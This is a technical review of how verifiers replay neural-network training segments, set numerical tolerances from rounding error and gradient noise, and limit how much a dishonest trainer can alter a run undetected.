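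Mixture-of-experts models need an extra rule, since a tiny numerical difference can send a token to another expert. TAO proposes agreeing in advance on how to break near-ties, for example by always choosing the first expert in a fixed order. Both sides would still have to agree on how close two scores must be to count as a near-tie, and a score gap close to that cutoff could cause the same problem.

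### Calibrated limits and theoretical bounds

Instead of measuring honest differences, a verifier can calculate how large rounding errors could possibly be. For a sum of n numbers, the standard worst-case bound is approximately

error ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_n|)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, or 2⁻²⁴ in fp32. If the errors are independent and average to zero, a tighter probabilistic bound replaces n − 1 with about 4√n and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers, the worst-case factor is 4,095 and the probabilistic one about 256, so the second bound is 16 times tighter.

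The worst-case rounding error also depends on the order of addition. *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for training neural networks, gives a factor of n − 1 for adding n numbers one after another and log₂ n for adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. For 4,096 numbers, the factors are 4,095 and 12. A verifier who doesn't know the trainer's order has to allow for the larger factor.

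For each kind of limit, Yao and colleagues tested how often a provider who knew the limits could change the model's answer while keeping every operation within them. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, which depended on how unlikely the desired answer was at the start.

| Model | Calibrated limits, with or without the factor of 3 | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
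| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

For the language models, worst-case bounds were too loose to protect the output. For ResNet-152, the calibrated and theoretical errors were similar in size, so the choice between calibrated and worst-case thresholds mattered less.

The room for manipulation also grew almost in proportion to the safety factor. With unmultiplied limits, failed attempts on Qwen3-8B closed about 4% of the gap between the original answer and the desired one. Doubling the limits raised this to about 8%, and tripling them raised it to about 11%.

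Theoretical bounds are still useful because an output outside the worst-case bound proves there was an error or an undeclared change, on any hardware that follows the rounding standard. An output outside a calibrated limit could come from an honest replay on a machine that was missing from the calibration. TAO uses both for this reason. A dispute over one operation ends immediately if the output falls outside the theoretical bound. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operation and votes using the calibrated limits. The theoretical bound is valid for GPU matrix units, which follow their own rounding rules, only if it includes a model of those units.

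Neither bound is practical for a whole training segment. Yao and colleagues don't even carry their bounds from one operation to the next, because the combined bound would be too loose for a deep network. Over many training steps, a worst-case bound would also have to assume that differences grow as fast as the curvature permits.

### When the inputs change

Calibrated limits depend on the inputs used to set them. The rounding error of a sum depends on the size of its terms, so a correct operation can have small errors on ordinary inputs and much larger ones on unusual inputs.

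This problem is severe in tests of individual GPU kernels. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, tuned tolerances to flag at most 1% of correct runs. The same tolerances flagged about 30% of correct runs when the inputs covered a much wider range of sizes or had a large common offset. A different method calculates a new bound for each input from a description of where the kernel rounds. It flagged none of these runs, although it gave no verdict on about 7% of them. It also detected 116 of 124 inserted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for common fixed tolerances.

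These results seem to contradict those of Yao and colleagues, who found that theoretical bounds were too loose and that calibrated limits produced no false alarms. Much of the disagreement comes from what they tested. Shi looked for accidental faults in single kernels, often in 16-bit formats, and knew how each kernel rounds. Yao and colleagues considered a provider who exploits all the error the tolerance allows across thousands of fp32 operations, and they calibrated and tested on similar data. A verifier without a full description of the trainer's kernels could not calculate bounds as tight as those in Shi's tests.

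The calibration rule also affects how often correct runs fail. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets each limit at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of errors from correct runs. This caused 20 new failures, mostly for operations whose typical errors are so small that the limit fell below a few outliers. In Shi's tests, the same rule flagged 31% to 41% of later correct runs. OVIG and TAO set the limit at three times the largest honest error, which makes such failures less likely, but they can still happen. For example, 1.1% of honest segments failed after a change of dataset.

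In training, the inputs to every operation change as the weights change. Gradient differences decline after the early steps, which helps the verifier, but a loss spike or a new phase of training with different data could make them grow again. The safest response is to include honest segments from each planned phase in the calibration, although nobody can plan for a loss spike.

### Rare large differences

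Some honest steps differ far more than the rest, even without a change of data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum size and adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. A GPU computes the gradients, and a protected area of a CPU recomputes randomly chosen ones. That area also holds the weights, so each check covers a single step and differences can't accumulate across steps.

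The two gradients were almost identical on most steps, but the difference was about ten times larger on rare steps, typically when an example's gradient was right at the clipping limit. A tolerance near the typical difference would stop honest runs, while a tolerance near the larger one would give a dishonest trainer ten times more room than necessary at every step.

One solution is to treat small and large differences separately. If the difference is below a first threshold, the verifier accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total, and stops the run if the total exceeds a budget. If the difference is above the threshold, the verifier recomputes the gradient in 64-bit precision, which removes most of its rounding error. It accepts the step if the GPU's result is close to this more accurate one, but it can do this only a limited number of times per run. Even in an honest run,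 the total grows with every step, so longer runs need larger budgets.

Ge and colleagues aimed to stop at most one honest run in 1,000. For most of their models, they could check this only on the runs used to set the limits, which makes the limits look better than they are. For one language model, they fixed the limits and then trained again with a new seed, and the chance of stopping that run was far below the target. Su and colleagues also use separate training steps for calibration and testing, although in the basic test both sets of steps come from the same training run.

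New hardware requires new measurements under both schemes. Ge and colleagues recalibrate for every new family of GPUs. After a change in the trainer's software, they first test whether honest differences still fall within the calibrated range, and recalibrate only if they don't. Yao and colleagues would update the limits when an unfamiliar device causes harmless disputes. A dishonest trainer could exploit this by blaming a failed segment on a new chip and asking for looser limits. The verifier should therefore base any new limits on its own honest replays on that chip, never on the disputed segment.

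## Using gradient noise as a yardstick for harmless differences

Replaying honest segments shows a verifier how far apart two correct runs can end, but not how large a difference would matter. Multiplying the largest honest difference by 3 or 10 allows for noise that the calibration missed, but doesn't measure the effect on the model. Gradient noise could provide a reference point for that. Training draws its batches at random, so another draw would have led to slightly different weights. If the replayed weights differ from the reported ones by much less than another draw would have changed them, the difference arguably doesn't matter.

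### Numerical noise and gradient noise

Gradient noise and numerical noise both make training results vary, but only numerical noise appears in a replay. The verifier reuses the trainer's checkpoint, batches and settings, so the only variation left is numerical noise, which Choi and colleagues model as a random term for the hardware. Any error from batches that represent the full dataset poorly is the same for both parties. To observe gradient noise, the verifier would have to train from the same checkpoint on different batches.

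Numerical noise is the lower limit for the tolerance, because a verifier who sets the tolerance any lower will reject honest trainers. Gradient noise is a possible upper limit, because reported weights that differ from the replay by more than this are as far off as if the trainer had used different data.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, prove a general version of the floor and ceiling. The share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept determines the smallest usable threshold, and the share of false steps it will tolerate determines the largest. If the largest is below the smallest, no threshold meets both demands. To calculate their ceiling, the verifier must know how false updates are distributed, which depends on the cheater. A ceiling based on gradient noise requires only the training data and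 the model, but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of catching cheats.

Nobody seems to have tested a tolerance defined as a share of gradient noise, even on small models. The closest precedent is from Jia and colleagues, who allow any tolerance between the largest honest replay error and the distance between two independently trained models. A tolerance based on gradient noise applies the same idea to one segment with a shared starting point, so the upper limit adjusts to the segment's length and learning rate. Su and colleagues calibrate their tolerance from honest replays alone, and Shavit notes only that the tolerance depends on the replay noise and the number of steps.

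### How far gradient noise moves the weights

Let G be the true gradient, the average over all the training data. A batch of B examples gives an estimate of G, which equals G plus noise that averages to zero and has covariance Σ/B (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). The matrix Σ describes how the gradient varies from one example to the next. Its diagonal holds the variance for each weight, and trace(Σ) is the sum of that diagonal. The squared length of the noise averages trace(Σ)/B, so a batch four times as large halves the noise's typical length.

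For example, take a model with a single weight and four training examples whose gradients are −1, 1, 3 and 5. The true gradient is 2 and the trace is 5. If the program draws batches of five examples, with repeats allowed, the noise has a variance of 1, so a batch gradient typically differs from the true gradient by about 1.

Over k steps of plain gradient descent, the weights move by −η times the sum of k batch gradients. Suppose that G and Σ hardly change during the segment and that the batches are independent. The true gradients then add up to k · G. The noise terms partly cancel, and their variances add up to k · trace(Σ)/B. The typical distance that gradient noise moves the weights is therefore

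N = η · √(k · trace(Σ) / B)

Two runs that start from the same checkpoint and use independent batches typically end √2 · N apart.

The formula needs a correction when a segment covers much of an epoch. Most programs don't repeat examples within an epoch, and McCandlish and colleagues point out that the variance is then proportional to 1/B − 1/D, where D is the size of the dataset. By the same reasoning, N should be multiplied by √(1 − kB/D) for a segment that starts at the beginning of the epoch. This factor is 0.71 halfway through the epoch and zero at the end, because by then every order has used the same examples. The order still matters in practice because the weights change along the way, so the formula is useful only for segments much shorter than an epoch.

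### Estimating the trace from two batch sizes

Calculating the trace directly would require a separate gradient for every example. McCandlish and colleagues found a cheaper method that uses only the lengths of gradients. The squared length of a batch gradient averages ‖G‖² + trace(Σ)/B. With a small batch of size b and a large one of size B, subtracting one average from the other removes ‖G‖² and leaves

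trace(Σ) ≈ (‖g_b‖² − ‖g_B‖²) / (1/b − 1/B)

Suppose four GPUs share a batch of 100 examples, 25 each. The squared length averages 0.20 for the gradients on the individual GPUs and 0.08 for the combined gradient. The trace is then 0.12 / 0.03 = 4, and ‖G‖² is 0.08 − 4/100 = 0.04.

Training on several GPUs produces both kinds of gradient anyway, so the measurement adds almost no computation. Single readings are noisy, so *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages both quantities over many steps. The verifier, not the trainer, should measure the trace at the checkpoints, because a trainer who reports too large a trace gets a looser tolerance.

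Dividing the trace by ‖G‖² gives the gradient noise scale, S. It is the batch size at which the noise is as large as the true gradient, and in the example it is 4 / 0.04 = 100. The noise scale links N to the segment displacement:

N / displacement ≈ √(S / (S + k · B))

With S and B both at 100, gradient noise makes up 71% of the displacement after one step and 10% after 100 steps. The share falls because the true gradient pushes the weights in the same direction at each step, while the noise largely cancels.

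Aach and colleagues report the newest and broadest measurements, from 433 training runs of models with 11 million to 1 billion weights. The noise scale reached hundreds of images for image generators, tens of thousands of images for classifiers and about a million tokens for language models. In well-tuned runs, the noise scale was roughly the same for all model sizes at the same loss, so a small model can give a first estimate for a large one. Because the noise scale is the trace divided by ‖G‖², the verifier still has to measure ‖G‖² on the large model to get the trace.

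The noise scale also varied by nearly a factor of ten when the learning rate was 8 or 16 times higher, and each configuration was run with only one random seed. Because of the square root, a tenfold error in S changes the ceiling, as a share of displacement, by a factor of about three at most.

### A worked floor and ceiling

Take a learning rate of 0.001, a trace of 4, a batch size of 100 and a segment of 100 steps. Gradient noise moves the weights by

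N = 0.001 × √(100 × 4 / 100) = 0.002

Suppose rounding adds a random error of 0.000001 at each step. Over 100 steps, these errors build up to about √100 × 0.000001 = 0.00001. A tolerance of 5% of gradient noise is 0.0001, ten times the accumulated rounding error. With ‖G‖ = 0.2, as in the previous example, the segment displacement is about 0.02, so the tolerance is about 0.5% of the displacement.

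The 5% threshold is a choice, but it corresponds to a limit on how many training examples a trainer could secretly replace. Replacing one example in a batch changes the batch gradient by the difference between the new and old examples' gradients, divided by the batch size B. If the trainer replaces m of a segment's examples with others drawn at random, the weights typically move by η · √(2m · trace(Σ)) / B. This movement is at most a fraction f of gradient noise if the trainer replaces no more than a fraction f²/2 of the segment's examples. That limit doesn't depend on the batch size, segment length or trace(Σ), because they cancel.

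| Tolerance, as a share of gradient noise | Examples a trainer could typically replace at random |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 800 |
| 10% | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 100% | 1 in 2 |

In the worked example, the segment uses 10,000 training examples, so a tolerance of 5% of the gradient noise lets the trainer replace about 12 of them. A tolerance equal to the full gradient noise would be useless for checking the data, since the trainer could replace half of it.

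The same conversion shows how loose other rules are. Jia and colleagues suggested using the average size of a few gradient updates as the tolerance. One update in the example moves the weights by 0.001 × √0.08, or about 0.00028. A tolerance of that size is 14% of gradient noise for a segment of 100 steps, so the trainer could replace 1 example in 100. For a one-step segment it is 141%, which is enough to replace the entire batch.

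### When the floor is too high

If numerical noise exceeds the chosen share of gradient noise, no tolerance can both accept honest trainers and stay below the ceiling. Shorter segments help in some cases. The table extends the example to other lengths.

| Steps | 5% of gradient noise | Numerical noise, random | Numerical noise, always in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
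| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Random rounding errors and gradient noise both grow with the square root of the number of steps, so their ratio is the same at every segment length and shortening the segment doesn't help. Errors that all push in one direction grow faster, reaching the tolerance at 100 steps and exceeding it tenfold at 10,000, so the verifier needs segments well below 100 steps. Shorter segments also help when the shape of the loss amplifies errors exponentially, because the formula for N doesn't account for that amplification.

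Higher precision lowers the floor at every segment length. The best available evidence comes from Suliman and colleagues, who tested attacks that replace a batch with another that has nearly the same gradient. When the attack had to replace every example in the batch, even the best substitutes changed the weights at least 10,000 times as much as the largest honest replay error in fp32 and fp16, and about 100 times as much in bfloat16.

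A randomly drawn batch would usually differ at least as much as these chosen substitutes, so the factors are a rough lower limit on the ratio of gradient noise to numerical noise in a single step. A tolerance of 5% of gradient noise would be at least 500 times the floor in fp32 but might be only 5 times the floor in bfloat16. In fp32, replaying on another GPU model raised the honest error of one of these networks about tenfold. A similar increase in bfloat16 could put the floor above the tolerance.

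Large batches also narrow the gap. Suliman and colleagues varied the batch size from 50 to 2,000 and found that the honest error changed by at most a factor of ten, with no clear trend. But gradient noise falls with the square root of the batch size. In the worked example, raising the batch size from 100 to 10,000 would cut 5% of gradient noise to 0.00001, the same as the floor. This matters for language models, whose batches often contain a million tokens or more.

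A verifier that can't shorten the segments or raise the precision can look for hardware more similar to the trainer's. If it finds none, it has to set its tolerance at a larger share of the gradient noise, and it can use the table of replaceable examples to state which changes would go undetected at that tolerance.

### Learning-rate schedules and Adam

Gradient noise changes over a training run, so a ceiling measured at the start can be wrong by the end. McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to rise during training mainly because the true gradient shrinks while the trace stays roughly constant. If so, the trace needs updating less often than the noise scale. Changing the learning rate has a more direct effect, because N is proportional to it.

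Aach and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak in their language-model and classifier runs. In the worked example, the same reduction lowers the ceiling, set at 5% of gradient noise, from 0.0001 to 0.00001. Rounding errors in the gradient shrink too, but errors from storing the rounded weights don't. If the storage errors dominate, the floor stays at 0.00001, leaving no gap between floor and ceiling. The verifier should therefore calculate the ceiling separately for each segment, using that segment's learning rate, batch size and trace.

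Some schedules leave the ceiling unchanged. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) doubled the batch size twice during training and multiplied the learning rate by √2 each time. These changes cancel in the formula for plain gradient descent, so N for a given number of steps stays the same if the trace does.

Adam breaks the formula because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. That size includes the noise. If noise dominates the batch gradient, dividing by it leaves a random step of about η for every weight, however large the noise was. For a model with n weights, and a segment much longer than the memory of Adam's momentum, the result is roughly

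N ≈ η · √(k · n)

N no longer depends on the trace or the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a million weights and 100 steps, N is about 1. Weights with strong, steady gradients vary less than this estimate implies, so the true N is lower.

This estimate is consistent with a known rule for Adam, that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. A larger batch means fewer steps for the same amount of data, so N stays constant only if the learning rate grows this way. Merrill and colleagues use the rule, and Aach and colleagues found that quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate gave nearly identical noise-scale curves. But McCandlish and colleagues got mixed results when they adjusted gradients by Adam's running averages before computing the noise scale.

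For Adam, measuring N is safer than calculating it. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint, including the optimizer state, and trains for k steps on each of several alternative sets of batches. It then divides the typical distance between the end points by √2 to get N. This estimate includes the effects of momentum, Adam's scaling and any amplification by the loss surface. Each alternative requires as much computing as one replay. The alternative batches must contain either new examples or the segment's own examples drawn with replacement. Shuffling the segment's examples would greatly understate N, for the same reason that gradient noise nearly vanishes over a full epoch.

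### Is a difference below gradient noise harmless?

Using another random seed would have moved the weights by N, and nobody would have considered the resulting model worse, so a difference 20 times smaller should matter even less. This argument is reasonable for differences that, like gradient noise, are random and have no preferred direction. Rounding errors between two machines that faithfully run the same training procedure are often close to that.

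Even for random differences, distance is an imperfect measure of the effect on the model. In the analysis of McCandlish and colleagues, gradient noise raises the expected loss after one step by

½ · η² · trace(H · Σ) / B

where H is the Hessian. Noise therefore does more damage in directions where the loss curves sharply. The plain trace ignores this, which is justified only if the curvature is the same in every direction.

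Research on batch sizes gives an indirect test of how much this matters. The critical batch size is the largest batch that still gets about the same loss from the same amount of data. If the plain trace captured the effect of gradient noise on training, the noise scale should predict the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues found that it did, to within about a factor of ten, on a wide range of tasks. Merrill and colleagues found that it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude on more recent language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Aach and colleagues also found underestimates for language models and image generators, though much smaller ones, and overestimates for classifiers. The two later groups used stricter or different definitions of the critical batch size, which explains part of the disagreement. Still, a verifier can't assume that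 a difference 5% as large as the gradient noise does 5% as much damage to training.

**Consistent differences.** A small push in the same direction at every step adds up in proportion to the number of steps, k, while gradient noise grows with √k. Suppose a trainer adds a push equal to 1% of each step's gradient noise. The total push reaches 5% of the accumulated gradient noise, N, after 25 steps and 10% after 100. A verifier with a tolerance of 5% would reject the 100-step segment but accept segments shorter than 25 steps. Shortening segments to reduce numerical noise therefore lets a trainer add a larger steady push without being rejected, and the push can continue from one segment to the next.

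The true gradient is a steady push, and it can be small compared with the noise. Suppose a language model has a noise scale of a million tokens and trains with plain gradient descent on batches of 131,072 tokens. In a single step, the noise is 2.8 times as large as the true gradient, so a tolerance of 5% of the noise equals 14% of the true gradient. A trainer could remove a seventh of the learning from that step and still pass the check. If the noise scale were 400 times the batch size, the trainer could remove all of it. Over a segment of 100 steps, the share a trainer could remove falls to a tenth in each case.

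Fang and colleagues propose limiting differences in the direction of an update as well as its size. They show that a threshold proportional to the length of the shorter update, reported or replayed, does both. If the divergence is less than that length, the angle between the two updates is below 60 degrees. This rule stopped all the attacks known to them, although they did not prove it optimal. But it would not stop a trainer from removing the true gradient in a very noisy step, because the length of an update includes the noise. When the noise scale is 400 times the batch size, one update is about 20 times as long as the true gradient. Removing the true gradient then changes the update by about 5% of its length and turns it by about 3 degrees.

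Gradient noise spreads over a huge number of directions, but a trainer can put the whole permitted difference into one. If the noise of 0.002 in the worked example spreads evenly over a million weights, only about 0.000002 of it lies along any one direction. A difference of 0.0001 that the trainer puts in a single direction is within the tolerance but 50 times as large as the noise in that direction. With a billion weights, it would be about 1,600 times as large. Real gradient noise is uneven, and a trainer can look for directions with little of it.

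The targeted attacks of Su and colleagues confirm that this is a practical problem, since they succeeded within the largest honest weight distance. A tolerance between the floor and gradient noise would usually be looser than that distance. A verifier can therefore use gradient noise to recognize that a tolerance is too high, but not to justify raising one that already accepts honest trainers. Comparing each weight's difference with that weight's gradient noise would make concentrated changes easier to find, though nobody seems to have tried this on replayed training.

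Some changes matter for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. Suppose a person asks whether a company trained on their medical record, and the company hands over a false training log with another record in its place. The company's answer would be false even though the model would be practically the same with either record. By the formula for replaced examples, one swap in a single step with a batch of 2,000 typically amounts to 3% of gradient noise, which passes at a tolerance of 5%. Suliman and colleagues found that the effect of such a swap in fp32 ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest replay error. It was smallest for examples the model already predicted well, because their gradients were tiny. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, some swaps had no more effect than honest numerical noise.

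## What a tolerance lets through over a whole training run

Even rare failures of honest segments add up over an audit. If honest segments fail at a rate a and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − a)^n

provided the failures are independent. At the highest rate that Su and colleagues measured, 0.433%, a verifier who checks 50 segments and rejects a run after one failure would turn away about 20% of honest trainers.

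### False alarms over many checks

Some audits involve more checks than segments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a system that divides both the training steps and the model's layers into blocks that a verifier can check separately. With eight blocks of layers, 50 segments would mean 400 checks. At the same failure rate, about 82% of honest trainers would fail at least one.

The same segments of a run may also fail every time they are replayed. Suppose 2 of an honest run's 500 segments would fail. An audit of 50 segments then has a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of all 500 is certain to include both. Auditing more segments raises the chance of catching a fake, as in the bound that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but also the chance of a false alarm.

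False alarms also weaken penalties. Under the payment rule of Su and colleagues, the fee and penalty together must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the chance of catching a cheat and the chance of rejecting an honest trainer. If 1% of the segments are fake, an audit of 50 randomly drawn segments catches the trainer about 39% of the time. If the whole audit falsely rejects an honest trainer 0.5% of the time, the difference is about 39 percentage points. Raising the false rejection rate to 20% reduces the difference to about 20 points, so the fee and penalty together have to be about twice as large.

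The simplest remedy is to lower the failure rate per segment. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over 50 segments, the verifier needs a rate of at most 0.02% per segment, which usually means a wider tolerance. The increase depends on how quickly honest errors become rarer as they get larger. If they follow a bell curve centered on zero, lowering the rate from 0.433% to 0.02% requires a tolerance about 30% wider. If errors ten times as large are only ten times as rare, the tolerance must be about 22 times as wide.

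The verifier can instead replay a failed segment on different hardware and reject the segment only if it fails again. If the two replays failed independently, an audit of 50 segments would reject about 0.1% of honest trainers. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because the verifier compares both replays with the same reported weights. If unusual rounding on the trainer's machine caused the first failure, the second replay will probably fail too. If half of the failed segments fail again, the audit still rejects about 10% of honest trainers.

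Su and colleagues have every member of a committee replay all the drawn segments and then vote. If five members make independent errors at a rate of 0.433% per segment, a single vote on the whole of a 50-segment audit would reject about 5% of honest trainers. Voting on each segment separately would reject about 0.004%, although errors on the trainer's side would again affect all the members.

A third option is to reject a run only after several failures. The table assumes 50 draws, with honest segments failing 0.433% of the time and fake segments always failing.

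| Failures needed to reject the run | Honest trainers rejected | Cheats missed when a tenth of the run is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11% |

Requiring two failures is a good tradeoff against a trainer who fakes a tenth of the run, but not against one who needs only one fake segment, because that segment alone can never lead to a rejection. The verifier can limit this weakness by adding a second, much higher threshold. The verifier then rejects the run after one failure above the higher threshold, and counts only failures between the two thresholds toward the required two.

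### How tolerated differences add up

Differences within the tolerance also accumulate. Each replay starts from the checkpoint that the trainer reported, which includes whatever the trainer changed in earlier segments. The verifier therefore measures only the difference added in each segment, not the total distance from the run an honest trainer would have produced. A trainer can make a change just under the tolerance in every segment, always in the same direction, and pass every check, even if the verifier replays all the segments instead of a sample.

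In the earlier worked example, gradient noise moved the weights by 0.002 over a segment of 100 steps, and the tolerance was 5% of that, or 0.0001. Over 1,000 segments, pushes of 0.0001 in the same direction add up to 0.1. The movement from gradient noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so over the same 100,000 steps it comes to 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.063.

| Segments | Steady push at the tolerance | Gradient noise | Honest rounding errors, if random |
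|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.0003 |

The accumulated push becomes as large as the accumulated gradient noise after 400 segments. A push equal to a fraction f of each segment's gradient noise reaches this point after 1/f² segments, so a 1% tolerance would delay it to 10,000 segments. Comparing total lengths understates the problem, because gradient noise spreads over many directions. With a million weights, the push of 0.1 is about 1,600 times as large as the noise along the push's direction.

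These calculations assume that the loss is flat in the direction of the push. Where the loss curves upward, training pulls the weights back, and the drift stops growing once the pull matches the push. A push of 0.0001 per segment is 0.000001 per step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 1, the drift levels off at 0.001, a hundredth of what it would reach in a flat direction. This pull may do little to prevent a hidden behavior that appears only on unusual inputs. Such a behavior hardly affects the loss on ordinary training data, so the direction that produces it may well be flat.

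A single replay of all 100,000 steps would show a difference of about 0.1, while 5% of the gradient noise over those steps is only about 0.003. But honest replays of that length can end almost as far apart as unrelated models, so the verifier can't simply use longer segments.

### Limits on the running total

The verifier can keep the segments short and limit the total difference as well. Let e₁ be the difference between the replayed and reported weights in the first drawn segment, with a plus or minus sign for every weight, e₂ the difference in the second, and so on up to e_q. The verifier adds these differences weight by weight and measures the length of the result:

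‖e₁ + e₂ + … + e_q‖

Random errors partly cancel in this sum, but a steady push in one direction accumulates. Suppose the verifier draws 50 segments, and honest errors are 0.00001 per segment. The sum is about √50 × 0.00001, or 0.00007, for an honest trainer, and 50 × 0.0001, or 0.005, for one who pushes up to the tolerance of 0.0001 every time. Limiting the sum to 0.0007, ten times the honest value, would restrict the average push to 0.000014 per segment, about a seventh of what the tolerance alone allows. The verifier needs to store only one extra set of numbers the size of the model.

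A test for a common direction can find even smaller pushes. For a model with d weights, the cosine between two unrelated differences is typically about 1/√d, or 0.001 for a million weights. If every difference contains a shared push a tenth as large as the random error, the cosine averages about 0.01. The verifier could not detect such a push with any tolerance for single segments, but with 50 segments it can average the cosine over 1,225 pairs.

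Honest errors can also share a direction, because different GPU kernels produce systematic differences. An honest trainer using a different chip from the verifier's might therefore appear to be pushing the training steadily in one direction. To avoid rejecting that trainer, the verifier has to calibrate the limit using sums of honest differences between the same two chips.

A dishonest trainer can also gradually change the direction of the push, so that the signed differences partly cancel while their effect on the model's behavior still builds up. Adding up the lengths of the differences prevents this cancellation, but honest errors then no longer cancel either. In the example, 50 honest errors add up to 0.0005 instead of 0.00007, so the limit has to be about seven times looser.

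### A budget for the whole run

Ge and colleagues use an unsigned total in their scheme for differentially private training, where a protected area of a CPU checks a random tenth of the GPU's gradients. They assume that a dishonest trainer will exploit whatever the tolerance allows, and calculate how much can pass over a whole run. They measure this in units of the clipping limit, the length of the longest gradient the scheme accepts in any step.

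For the RoBERTa language models, differences of up to 0.0016 count toward a running total, which must not exceed 0.088. A trainer who stayed just below 0.0016 at every step would reach that limit after 55 checked steps, or about 550 of the run's 14,000 to 15,000 steps. At most 25 checked steps may differ by more than 0.0016, and the gradients at those steps must be within about 0.012 of the 64-bit recomputation.

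The total covers only the checked steps, so Ge and colleagues also had to limit the differences that could pass on unchecked steps. The trainer submits each gradient before the protected area randomly decides whether to check it, so the trainer cannot save large differences for unchecked steps. On average, a tenth of all tolerated differences fall on checked steps. A run whose tolerated differences add up to much more than ten times the permitted total can therefore pass only by luck, and a standard probability bound limits how likely that is.

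The table compares the resulting budgets with what the largest tolerance would allow if the trainer could use it at every step. A run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its budget and still passing.

| Model | Steps | Total without a budget | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 14,210 to 15,330 | 168 to 182 | 5.48 |
| GPT-2 | 5,630 to 6,570 | 28 to 32 | 9.50 |
| Image classifier | 5,000 | 7.3 | 2.51 |

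The budget reduces the possible manipulation by about 97% for RoBERTa and by roughly two thirds for the other two models. The guarantee covers trainers who adapt to earlier steps, and it doesn't assume that the differences a dishonest trainer introduces resemble honest ones. Poor calibration could cause false alarms but would not invalidate the bound.

The bound covers the size of the differences, not their effect on the model. Ge and colleagues measured that effect at 12 points in training by steering the model toward a chosen target. One unit of tolerated difference moved the model almost exactly as far as one unit of forgery, so the RoBERTa budget is equivalent to between five and six forged steps. They consider fewer than 50 forged steps tolerable, because 50 improved the model's scores by less than one point on all but one task, where the gain was 2.3 points. That judgment assumes the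 trainer wants a better model. They also calculate that forged steps aimed at one person's record could, in the worst case, multiply that person's privacy loss by hundreds.

The same accounting could work for segment replay if the verifier added up the divergences of the segments it sampled. In both settings, later training can amplify an early difference, so a limit on the total does not limit how far the final weights can be from those of an honest run.

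### Why nobody can prove that a threshold is optimal

Fang and colleagues show that a best threshold exists but that nobody knows how to calculate it. Noise scatters honest versions of an update around an average. As a ball centered on that average grows, the share of honest versions inside it rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so some smallest ball contains, for example, 99% of them. Its radius is the tightest threshold that still accepts 99% of honest versions of that update.

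To calculate the radius, the verifier needs to know how noise scatters the updates. The scatter depends on the current weights, settings, hardware and software, and no precise model of it exists. Without one, the verifier can't show that a threshold leaves a cheater as little room as possible. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove the original replay protocol either secure or insecure.

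Checking only part of a run raises a similar problem. A formal guarantee would need a small set of updates that is sure to include an invalid one if the run contains any, and nobody knows how to find such a set. Checking a secret random sample of updates avoids this problem, but it gives a probability of catching an invalid update rather than certainty.

A verifier can still use sampling to estimate how often honest replays exceed a threshold, at least on machines available for testing. Ge and colleagues also prove a limit on the total tolerated difference without modeling the noise. But neither method can show that an honest trainer on an untested machine will pass, or that differences within the threshold are harmless.

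### Repairs that restrict the trainer's choices

Attackers defeated early schemes with static tolerances by constructing false records that stayed within the threshold on replay. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had yet fixed this weakness in schemes based on retraining. In their alternative, the verifier ignores the submitted data, constructs artificial data that would reproduce the reported path of the weights, trains new models on it, and tests how well those models perform. This method picks the most credible of several people who claim to own a model, so a client can't use it to check whether a single trainer followed instructions.

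Choi and colleagues keep replay but leave the trainer fewer choices. They report that their methods together catch all the attacks published by 2023. Their rule computes the seed from the dataset, which fixes the starting weights as well as the data order, so a forger can't design examples that lead from one false checkpoint to the next. The trainer may still pick a 32-bit number, which gives about 4 billion possible orders, but they argue that a forger could search these only by trial and error.

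Fang and colleagues recommend that the trainer commit to the dataset as well as the checkpoints, which makes it harder to invent a training history for a finished model.

The other repair uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of a training example as

average loss on held-out examples − loss on the training example

In a GPT-2 run, the average memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then faded. A verifier can test for this pattern without retraining. These tests use 1% of the data and take about 1.3% of the original training compute, so the verifier can apply them to every segment.

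Checking for memorization peaks makes invented checkpoints much easier to find. In one test, Choi and colleagues trained a model for five checkpoints, then reported points on a straight line from the fifth checkpoint to a different final model. They chose the points so that the validation loss looked normal, but the memorization peaks were missing.

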